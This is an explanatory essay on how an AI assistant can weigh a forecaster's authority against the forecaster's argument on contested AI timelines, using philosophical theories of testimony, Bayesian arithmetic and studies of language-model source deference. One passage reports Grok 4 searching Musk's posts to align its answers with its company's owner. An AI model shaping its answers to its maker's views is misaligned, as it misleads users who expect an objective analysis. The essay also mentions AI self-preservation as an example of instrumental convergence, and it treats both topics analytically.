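# How AI assistants should weigh a forecaster's authority against the forecaster's argument

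## What makes a forecast contested, and what it means to trust a speaker

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary language. People use assistants to look up facts, but they also ask about things nobody knows yet, such as when AI will do most office work or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters have published conflicting answers to these questions. In deciding how to respond, an assistant can consider the reasons a forecaster gives or who the forecaster is. Philosophers have long studied the second kind of evidence under the name of testimony. Researchers who study language models have begun to study it more recently, mostly by changing the name attached to a claim and checking how the model's answer changes.

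Suppose a user pastes two forecasts into a chat. In one, the head of a large AI company tells an interviewer, without giving reasons, that AI will outperform most professionals at their jobs by the end of 2028. The other is a forty-page essay by a writer the user has never heard of. The writer splits professional work into kinds of task, estimates how fast AI systems have improved at each kind and how often they still fail, and concludes that there is a 20% chance of this happening by the end of 2028, with the mid-2030s more likely. The user asks the assistant what to believe.

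The example of the executive is realistic. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks" and said most computer-based office work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Suleyman pointed to the exponential growth of computing power, so he gave some support for the date, but very little. In August Elon Musk predicted in a reply on X that AI would match or exceed people at nearly all digital work by the end of 2027 (Free Press Journal, *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*). Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and his rivals expect it sooner, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. These forecasts give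 different dates for different events, so a rule of believing whoever runs an AI company would not give the user a date.

### Why nobody can mark the answer yet

A forecast is contested when informed people disagree widely about it and its outcome is not yet known. For example, an assistant cannot defer to both Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, two computer scientists, on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, because Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and LeCun considers it effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

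Exam questions differ from contested forecasts because they have an answer key, and much of the research on models and authority relies on this. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, for instance, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam items, and told models that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured one of the options. The answer key lets a researcher check whether a model that follows the professor has moved towards the correct answer or away from it. If an assistant raises its probability from 20% to 60% on learning that a famous executive made the 2028 forecast, there is no answer key to check whether it blundered or made a sound inference.

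Some disputes about AI are about values, and no later event will prove one answer correct. For example, Field also asked respondents when people *should* build artificial general intelligence, with "never" as one of the options. The survey defined such a system as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A person can know exactly when it will arrive and still not know whether anyone ought to build it.

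The other end has forecasts that resolve next month, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting. Economists may disagree sharply about that too, but the wait is short. The same economists have also made dozens of similar calls, so anyone deciding whom to trust can check their records. The executive and the essayist can't be checked this way, because there aren't dozens of past transitions to AI that outperforms professionals.

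A forecast can stop being contested when its date arrives. Suleyman's window closes in August 2027, but that may not settle his prediction, because it combines a claim about what AI can do ("human-level performance") with a claim about what employers will have handed over to it ("fully automated", in the fuller quotation that The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives). By then, one could be true and the other false. Predictions that something "could" happen are even harder to settle. Angelo reports Musk saying in January 2026 that artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as that year, and a year without it would not contradict him.

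### Four facts about a speaker

Authority is the standing that leads a hearer to believe a claim because of who made it. It can rest on expertise or on prestige, and people easily mistake one for the other. For judging forecasts, it is better to define expertise narrowly, as knowledge or skill that makes a person more likely than others to be right *on a given question*. Prestige is fame, rank or affiliation, which may or may not go with expertise on that question. The usual academic definitions of expertise do not help much here. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) draws on the psychologist Ericsson, who defines expertise as special skill or knowledge gained through experience and instruction, and on Collins and Evans, for whom becoming an expert takes outside recognition as well as personal accomplishment. Including recognition in the definition makes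 it easier to mistake fame for knowledge.

A forecaster's track record and a speaker's interest in being believed also matter. A track record is how the forecaster's earlier predictions compare with what happened. An interest in being believed is whatever the speaker gains if hearers accept the claim, whether or not it is true.

A speaker can have expertise, a good forecasting record, prestige or a stake in the outcome without having the other three. Suppose you ask four people when AI will prepare company accounts without human help. An auditor has spent ten years testing accounting software and knows precisely where it fails, but has never published a forecast, is unknown outside the firm and has nothing to sell. A celebrated novelist has prestige but none of the other three. A pseudonymous player in forecasting contests has an excellent record on elections but has never looked at a balance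 sheet, and nobody knows whether that record carries over to accounting software. The fourth person has put their savings into a start-up that sells automated bookkeeping, knows little about the product, and wants people to believe that accountants will no longer be needed.

The executive in the two-forecast case has prestige, a vested interest and surely some expertise, including knowledge of systems the company has not released. The user doesn't know the executive's track record. Suleyman is in a similar position. The Decoder points out that Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic and runs Copilot, a widely used AI work tool.

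Expertise is also limited by subject, and is sometimes narrower than a job title suggests. Field surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning or AI safety and asked how well they knew certain ideas from both fields. One basic idea in AI safety is instrumental convergence, which holds that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The safety researchers knew less than the others about the harder concepts of machine learning. I would not rely on the exact figures, because only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

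Not knowing the terms used in the literature on AI risk doesn't make someone wrong about the risk, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read that literature.

When a speaker has an interest in being believed, their claim may still be true, but its strength as evidence changes, as a little arithmetic shows.

### Putting numbers on trust

A probability here is a degree of belief. Someone who gives the 2028 forecast a 20% chance would consider $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the forecast comes true. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that the forecast is true divided by the probability that it is false. For 20%, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4.

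The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the old odds are multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the assistant has worked through the essay and starts from the writer's 20%, or odds of 1:4, before considering the executive's statement. Heads of AI companies have reason to announce early dates in any case, so let the chance of such a statement be 90% if the forecast is true and 60% if it is false (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5:4 and the probability to about 27%. Suppose instead that the statement came from an equally informed person with nothing to gain, who would make it with probability 60% if the forecast were true and 10% if it were false. The ratio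 would then be 6, which would raise the odds to 6:4 and the probability to 60%.

On this account, trusting a speaker means treating the fact that they said something as evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio above 1. Deference means moving towards the speaker's belief as a result, and it can be entirely reasonable. The calculation assumes that the executive's statement adds something to what the essay already covers. Philosophers say that an argument "screens off" its author when the author's identity no longer matters to a hearer who knows the argument.

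On a multiple-choice exam, the likelihood ratio can be calculated exactly. Guo and colleagues describe a predictor that picks the correct one of four options with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for the option it picks is then *r* divided by (1 − *r*)/3. At *r* = 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the predictor's answer should not change the reader's belief. At 70%, the ratio is 7, which takes a reader with no idea of the answer from odds of 1:3 to 7:3, or a probability of 70%. The researchers use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition and a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting belief.

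No one can supply *r* for the executive, and even a stated figure is only another claim. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), for example, described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time but always had it point to a wrong option, and did not call a model over-trusting merely because it followed the 90% source. A hearer can also misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and then fail to use the estimate, a distinction that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits to work by Ashkinaze and colleagues. An assistant might make the second error by describing the executive's incentives accurately in one paragraph and adopting the executive's date in the next.

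One measure of a forecaster's track record is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gave a 70% probability to each of fifty different events, thirty-five of which happened, is calibrated at that level. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. If 30% of a set of questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated on that set.

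The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The person who always answers 30% scores 0.21 on that set, while someone who gave 90% to every event that happened and 10% to every one that did not would score 0.01. In the two-forecast case, the essayist's 20% will score 0.64 if AI outperforms most professionals by the end of 2028 and 0.04 if it does not. The executive stated no probability, but if the forecast is read literally, as 100%, it will score either 0, the best possible score, or 1, the worst. One outcome would not settle who reasons better, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

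### How a name reaches the model

An assistant never meets the executive. Whatever effect the name has on its answer must come through text, and text arrives by four routes.

An assistant can first learn to trust some sources over others during training. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, in which some names and publications often appear alongside claims that other texts confirm. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether a model can learn which sources are reliable this way. The researchers trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which contradicted each other. They added descriptions with no source attached, which agreed with TechNews 75% of the time in one version and 90% or 100% in others. The models came to give the more reliable outlet's answers, though no one had told them which outlet that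 was. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) pursued the same possibility. A famous executive appears often in the training text, while an unknown writer may not appear at all.

Names also reach an assistant through retrieved documents and tool results, such as web pages with bylines and mastheads. A source can influence a model even if the model has never encountered it before. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with invented newspapers, government agencies and private individuals, and found that models still favoured some kinds of source over others. They borrow two terms from research on human readers. *Presumed* credibility comes from general assumptions about a type of source, and *reputed* credibility comes from what third parties report about the source.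 The title "chief executive" on a page gives a forecaster presumed credibility before the forecaster has made any argument.

Users may also cite their own credentials. The user in the two-forecast case might add, "I'm an engineer at one of these companies, and I think 2028 is right." *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that models may discount such statements because any user can make them, and contrasts them with third-person credentials such as a board-certified physician's opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) likewise separates the user's own opinions from those the user reports from someone else. The distinction matters because sycophancy is different from source deference. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user beyond what the user's evidence warrants. It shows source deference when it adopts a claim because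 the text credits it to an expert, institution, document or tool. Sycophancy is a fault by definition, but source deference can be sensible or mistaken, depending on the source. The engineer's endorsement of the executive's date can prompt both.

Finally, developers write instructions that the user often cannot see. A consultancy, for example, could tell its assistant to rely on the firm's own forecasts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by "authority". OpenAI's come first, then the developer's, then the user's, while quoted text and tool results have none by default. This ranking determines whose instructions the assistant follows and has little to do with whose forecasts it should believe. An instruction on a web page to ignore rival forecasts has no authority by default, yet the forecast on that page may be the best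 available. The assistant may also have to follow instructions from a developer who knows nothing about AI timelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override.

Several of these routes operated together in an episode from July 2025. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked Grok 4, the new model from Musk's company xAI, which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and found that it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported the same behaviour. xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced a few days later, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and so tried to align itself with the company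 by searching for what xAI or Musk might have said. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI then revised the developer prompt to tell Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison had asked about a value judgement, but a question about when AI will outperform professionals could lead a model to search in the same way, and Musk has given a date for that. The new instruction did not address whatever the model had learned in training about anyone else's beliefs.

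## Three views of how authority and argument combine

xAI told Grok to answer from "independent analysis", but nobody works out most of their beliefs independently. The philosopher John Hardwig noticed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence himself. As Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, retells it, Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too big, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to collect it for all.

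In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that relying on experts is rational. Someone with good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim has a good reason to believe it. A layperson also knows less than the expert about the subject, so "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Hardwig held that a reason of this kind is not evidence that the claim is true, but Bayes' rule does not distinguish reasons to believe a claim from evidence for it. An expert's endorsement is evidence if experts find good reasons for true claims more often than for false ones, because its likelihood ratio is then above 1.

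Hardwig's layperson has only the expert's verdict, but an assistant often has the expert's argument as well. Philosophers disagree about how a hearer should weigh the two. Some hold that once the hearer fully knows the argument, the expert's credentials are nearly irrelevant. Others hold that the expert's verdict should replace the hearer's reasons. A third view counts both the verdict and the argument as evidence and allows for the overlap between them.

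### The argument replaces the author

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for ignoring credentials. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), he imagines four speakers and a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising claim about rocks and gives no reasons. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, makes an equally surprising one. Arthur gives Barry's claim a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. David then makes a surprising claim about physics and supports it with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie supports his with an argument full of leaps. Both say that this is the best explanation they can give to anyone. Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

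So far, a good reputation and a good argument have had the same effect. Their effects differ once Arthur asks Barry and Charles for their arguments and David and Ernie for their credentials. Barry and Charles give equally good technical cases, and their references check out, so Barry's lead over Charles should shrink to almost nothing. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, but David should still keep his large lead over Ernie.

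Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a causal graph in which a claim's truth tends to produce good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. A hearer who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that there is probably a good argument for it, and so that it is probably true. Once the hearer knows how good the argument is, they can infer nothing more from the expert's belief, which is what it means for the argument to "screen off" the expert.

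His everyday example is a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, you should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If you know the sprinkler is running, you should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that.

The same thing happens with an expert. Suppose, using invented figures, that a claim starts at 50%, and that a good argument for it exists with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The expert endorses the claim with probability 0.9 if a good argument exists and 0.3 if none does, since experts sometimes endorse things for bad reasons. The chance of an endorsement is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the claim is true, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.78 / 0.42, or about 1.86, so the endorsement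 alone takes a hearer from 50% to 65%. Finding the good argument has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which takes the hearer to 80%. A hearer who has both should also be at 80%, because once a good argument exists, the expert endorses the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true, which gives the endorsement a ratio of 1.

A careless listener would multiply 4 by 1.86 and get 88%. This is eight points too high because it counts the argument twice, once directly and once through the expert it convinced.

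The conclusion depends on three strong premises. Good arguments must be more common for true claims than for false ones. The expert's belief must depend on the truth only through the argument the hearer has seen. And the hearer must be able to tell how good that argument is. Yudkowsky states this last premise explicitly, saying that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to someone who can't follow them.

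In the two-forecast case, the unknown essayist gave an argument, which screens off the essayist's obscurity. An assistant that has read and checked all forty pages has little reason to trust them less because nobody has heard of the writer. The executive gave no argument that could screen off the executive's authority, so the assistant still has to decide how much weight to give the executive's statement.

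### The verdict replaces the hearer's reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the opposite view to explain why people should obey political authorities, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, calls its central claim the pre-emption thesis. When an authority believes something, that fact becomes the hearer's reason for believing it and replaces the hearer's other reasons instead of joining them. The hearer still has those other reasons but doesn't weigh them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, relays Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light who knows she is in a hurry and what a ticket costs, but stops because the law requires it, without weighing either.

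Lackey describes the authority's verdict as "normatively" screening off the hearer's reasons. Yudkowsky uses a similar phrase for the reverse, in which argument screens off authority. His equation follows from a causal graph and is true or false of a given case, whereas preemption is a rule about which reasons a hearer ought to use.

The argument for the rule assumes a hearer who has judged, as carefully as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting the authority's beliefs than by working it out herself. If she gives the authority's verdict extra weight but still weighs it against her own opinion, Raz argues, her own opinion will sometimes win. In those cases she will go wrong at her own rate, which is higher than the authority's, so she can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

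An example shows why this is persuasive. Suppose the authority is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the hearer on 60%, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and the authority will be right in 73% of those disagreements. The hearer will be right 80% of the time if she always defers, but only 70% if she backs herself in a random half of the disagreements. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and subjects have to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about three times in four, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the actual order.

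The rule looks most attractive when the hearer's judgement is biased as well as weak. Lackey considers someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own, the sexism that distorts her opinion may also distort how she weighs the two.

But Raz's argument is about choosing sides, and a forecaster also has to say how likely something is. Arnon Keren raised a version of this problem: someone deciding whether to sell shares can only sell or keep them, while a believer can also suspend judgement. Zagzebski answers that the authority can suspend judgement too, and the hearer should then do the same. But the problem returns with probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the hearer with the 60% record should be 86% confident when she and the authority agree and 73% confident in the authority's answer when they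 don't. The rule of preemption leaves her at 80% in both cases. Over many questions, her Brier score will be 0.160 if she preempts and slightly better, at 0.156, if she weighs (lower is better). Weighing also puts her on the authority's side every time, so Raz is right about which side she should take but wrong about how sure she should be. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises a related objection about the case where the hearer and the authority already agree, and finds the results of replacing her reasons there especially bad.

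Lackey attacks the argument on other grounds. Even if always following the authority gave the best record, the hearer could get the same record without setting her own reasons aside, by giving the authority's word enough weight to outweigh them every time. But a better policy is to follow the authority except when she knows it is wrong. If the hearer in the example can identify with certainty the authority's errors on one question in twenty, her record rises from 80% to 85%, and she can identify them only by using the reasons that preemption tells her not to weigh.

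Absurd verdicts illustrate the problem. *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of trusted experts who tell you that it will rain millstones in your area tomorrow. Zagzebski's own example is a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that such a verdict can show that the speaker was never an authority on the matter, which leaves the rule intact for real authorities. Lackey gives a seemingly decisive answer, that the prescription looks absurd only against everything else the patient knows about pills, and comparing the two "just sounds like weighing". The abstract of *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a further objection, about experts who prey on those who trust them. A milder worry applies even if the executive in the two-forecast case is not a predator, because an assistant that stopped weighing its own reasons would also stop weighing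 what it knows about the executive's incentives.

Preemption has a more basic difficulty with contested forecasts, because it presupposes one authority to follow. Lackey points out that when two purported authorities disagree, the hearer can't choose between them on the strength of their support without doing what preemption forbids. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what a hearer still owes to people who know more if the preemption thesis must be rejected.

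### Both count as evidence

Lackey sees an expert as an adviser, whose testimony is always one piece of evidence that the hearer weighs with everything else. Her model is the expert witness at a trial. Jurors assess the witness's testimony along with the rest of the evidence, which often includes testimony from another expert for the other side. Philosophers call this the total-evidence view. It doesn't specify how much weight a given expert should get, which requires a model of how a source's reliability combines with what the source says.

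Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, supply one. The hearer doesn't know whether the source is reliable, so she averages over the two possibilities. The probability of getting a report if the claim is true is

P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable),

and the same formula with "false" in place of "true" gives the probability if the claim is false. Dividing the first by the second yields an ordinary likelihood ratio, which covers the message and the messenger together.

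There is therefore a limit to how far an imperfect source can move a hearer. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source would give the same report half the time whatever the truth. Evidence that would raise the hearer's confidence from 50% to 90% if it came from a perfectly reliable source now raises it to 74%, and evidence that would have raised it to 99% raises it to 79%. However strong the reported evidence is, her confidence should never exceed 80%. Hahn and colleagues plot the same levelling-off for a source with a 60% chance of being reliable.

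The ceiling applies only to claims the hearer takes on the source's word, and most arguments combine such claims with reasoning the hearer can check. A reader can check the essayist's step from rates of improvement to a date, whoever wrote it. But until someone looks up the rates themselves, they deserve only as much trust as the essayist does. This may be why Yudkowsky has Arthur look up the references before he stops caring who Charles is.

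Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people combine source and content in this way. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in Wales read short disputes, including one about whether a new drug was safe. The person defending the drug cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the other person should be. More experiments and a better source both raised the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. Together, they raised the ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. The model predicts this kind of interaction.

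In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates reported how strongly they themselves believed that an energy drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after reading a message recommending it. The message came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The watchdog was significantly more persuasive when the message relied on endorsements from athletes, but the source made no significant difference when the message gave statistics and test results.

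The strong message was strong because of claims such as a 6% gain in athletes' speed in "independent scientific tests", but readers had only the sender's word for those claims, and a spammer could have made them up. The result may show people doing what Yudkowsky recommends and ignoring who wrote an argument when the argument is strong. It may equally show that specific-looking numbers stop people from asking where the numbers came from. Hahn and colleagues consider the result compatible with their model, and with twenty people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

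*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) later presented a fuller model for claims that rest on an expert's word, with separate variables for expertise and trustworthiness. The separation matters for someone like the executive, who may know a great deal and still have reasons to slant the answer. In two experiments, the model's predictions broadly matched people's ratings of how convincing such claims were.

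A source's reliability need not be fixed in advance, either. Hahn and colleagues discuss theoretical work by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann on how an argument's content changes a hearer's opinion of its source. The more thorough and structured a stranger's argument is, the more expert the stranger seems. By page forty of a thorough, structured essay, the user has some evidence of the essayist's expertise, even if they had never heard of the essayist before.

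The total-evidence view includes the other two as special cases. If the hearer has the whole argument and can judge it, the expert's name has a likelihood ratio near 1, as Yudkowsky says. If the hearer can't judge the argument at all, they should rely almost entirely on the expert's verdict, much as Raz and Zagzebski recommend. Most real cases fall in between, and the right weighting depends on what the expert has left out and how well the hearer can judge the rest.

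### What the expert left out

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely make a full technical case to an audience that can follow it. Even when they seem to, he wrote, the arguments they present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. If he is right, the graph is missing a second path from the truth to the expert's belief, through evidence that the hearer never sees.

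In the earlier example, the hearer has found the good argument and gives the claim a probability of 80%. The expert can also have separate evidence that the hearer hasn't seen, which supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Given the good argument, the expert endorses the claim with probability 0.9 if the separate evidence supports it and 0.4 if it doesn't. The probability of an endorsement is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the endorsement raises the hearer's probability from 80% to about 86%.

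A refusal to endorse now also lowers the hearer's probability, from 80% to about 62%, because its ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. In the original example, a refusal would have changed nothing because the expert had nothing beyond the argument. An assistant that has read a good essay should therefore take some notice if well-informed people have read it and aren't convinced, even if they don't explain why.

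If the expert publishes the hidden evidence and it supports the claim, the hearer's confidence in the claim goes to 94% and the endorsement again stops mattering. So authority matters most when the expert knows something and can't or won't share it. The executive may be in this position, having seen systems the company hasn't released.

But silence about one's reasons is also evidence. Hahn and colleagues describe work on faint praise, in which a referee who writes only that James is punctual and polite lowers the reader's opinion of him. A referee who had something better to say would presumably have said it. The size of the effect depends on how expert the reader thinks the referee is. Suleyman of Microsoft publicly supported his forecast of 12 to 18 months with the growth of computing power, which anyone can look up. Either he had no stronger evidence or he was keeping it confidential.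 An assistant can't tell which, so it should give him some credit for hidden evidence, but less than his job would suggest.

Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this in the post: "In practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority." An expert is more likely than an amateur to have come across counterevidence, and hearing the expert's evidence doesn't remove that advantage. Judging the strength of a step in an argument may also require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He says people should believe a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it comes from him. He adds that he has a minor correction in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

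### Arguments the hearer cannot judge

Arthur can tell good arguments from bad ones, but suppose another hearer judges 90% of good arguments to be good, and 60% of bad ones too. The other numbers are the same as in the first example, in which the expert has no hidden evidence. The probability that this hearer finds the argument good is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 if it is false, a ratio of only about 1.27.

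| What the hearer has | Hearer who can judge arguments | Hearer who often can't |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's endorsement alone | 65% | 65% |
| An argument that seems good, alone | 80% | 56% |
| Both | 80% | 69% |

For the second hearer, the endorsement is stronger evidence than the argument, and it still raises her estimate from 56% to 69% after she has read the argument. If bad arguments seemed good to her as often as good ones do, she would learn nothing from reading them.

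In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes having been that reader. The essay opens with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find job candidates with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would accept a conclusion once they had a valid argument for it. Alexander came to doubt that this skill is always good to have. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world, and thought him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks got him out of this cycle. They were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so they couldn't all be correct. He concluded that feeling convinced was no guide to the truth, and went back to trusting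 historians on ancient history.

This case is hard for anyone who wants to judge by arguments alone, because Alexander had already read several rounds of arguments. It seems to favor Raz and Zagzebski, since he did best by deferring to people who knew more. But he decided to defer by weighing evidence, including evidence of his own gullibility, and the historians he deferred to largely agreed with one another. A reader who gives up on judging arguments about AI timelines has no such consensus to defer to.

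The example also shows the effect of selection. The arguments that get published, shared and remembered are the persuasive ones, so readers don't see a random sample. A false theory with a gifted advocate will have some persuasive arguments too. Persuasiveness becomes weaker evidence of truth as an audience filters more heavily for it.

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's objection but thought that people by default give authority too much credence where they can partly evaluate the arguments, so relying more on argument is the better habit. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations are relevant that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority. The same is partly true of AI timelines. In 2024, a commenter in the same thread thought that much of the public had since come to give authority too little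 credence by default. The commenter wrote that popular cranks explain things better than most experts do, and that their audiences wrongly believe they know enough to follow the technical arguments.

Lackey faces the same problem. She argues that hearers who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains the subject clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind, and can choose accordingly. She adds that someone wholly unreliable is no expert, however well they present their case. But if popular cranks explain things more clearly than experts, choosing by clarity could lead a hearer to a crank. These qualities make an adviser more useful to someone who already has grounds to think the adviser is usually right, but they are poor grounds for thinking so.

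### A language model as the hearer

An assistant has some of Arthur's advantages, such as wide reading, and lacks others. Part of Yudkowsky's concession was that a good authority knows about counterevidence that a lesser one would miss. If a model was trained on much of the published debate, its training data may include more of that counterevidence than the essayist has read, and with a search tool it can look for more. That weakens the case for preferring a famous author's essay to the same essay by an unknown author. But neither training nor search gives the assistant the executive's hidden evidence, which, if it exists, is in a company's unpublished test results.

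Training on a wide range of text also makes double counting easier. News sites repeat a famous executive's forecast many times, and other forecasters react to it. If those pages were in the training text, the model's starting estimate may already reflect the executive's view. Raising the estimate again when a user quotes the executive would be the same mistake as multiplying 4 by 1.86. If nobody discussed the essayist's argument, it is more likely to be new to the model.

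An assistant can read a whole essay but can't judge every part of it equally well. It can often check the algebra, rerun a calculation or trace a citation. It is much harder to tell whether the essayist divided professional work into the right kinds of task, or whether past rates of improvement will continue. The assistant should therefore apply screening off one step at a time, ignoring who the author is on the steps it can check but giving the author's experience some weight on the choice of categories. Forty pages of correct arithmetic could otherwise make the rest of the essay look sound too.

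Selection also affects which essays an assistant sees, because users tend to paste in essays that impressed them and search tools tend to return pages that other people found worth reading. An assistant can test an essay in a way that would have taken Alexander months, by writing the best case it can for a different date, at the same length and in the same style, and judging whether it is just as convincing. If it is, the original essay's polish is almost no evidence for its conclusion, and the assistant should rely on the premises it can verify. The check is imperfect because the assistant has to compare the two essays with the same uneven judgement.

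It is doubtful that a model could follow the preemption rule even if told to. The philosopher Trent Dougherty doubts that people can, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology of preemption needs close study. An essay in a model's input may influence the model even when it has been told to ignore the essay. Developers can instead enforce the first view by deleting the author's name before the model reads the text, or the second by deleting the argument. Either deletion removes something useful when the expert may have hidden evidence and the hearer can check only part of the argument.

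Zagzebski allows that inanimate objects such as GPS systems can be authorities for the people who use them. Some users will treat an assistant the same way. If the assistant simply adopts the executive's date and the user simply adopts the assistant's, the user ends up accepting a date that neither of them has evaluated.

Lackey describes a very similar case, in which Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the scans and is relying on a competent colleague who gave her the diagnosis without details. Lackey accepts that Matilda may well know the diagnosis is correct, but says she isn't in a position to state it flatly as his doctor, because she can't answer questions about it. An assistant that presents the executive's 2028 estimate as its own has the same problem when the user asks why it didn't say 2032.

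## Which facts about a forecaster are evidence

Unlike Matilda's patient, who has one diagnosis to believe or doubt, a user who asks when AI will outperform professionals faces conflicting answers from the people who seem to know most. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-experts problem. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them in judging the experts. Goldman thinks a novice who can't assess either expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better, so a layperson's trust in an expert needn't be blind, although Hardwig had described it that way.

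He lists five sources of such grounds: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records. An assistant knows more than this novice but is in much the same position on the parts of a forecast it can't check.

Goldman calls someone an expert in the strong sense if they hold many true beliefs about a subject's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. Being an expert in a weak sense only requires knowing the evidence and what prominent people have said about it. Yampolskiy and LeCun can both be experts on AI risk in the weak sense, but at most one of them is right about the chance of a catastrophe, and we can't tell which from their degrees or job titles.

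### Judging a debate without following it

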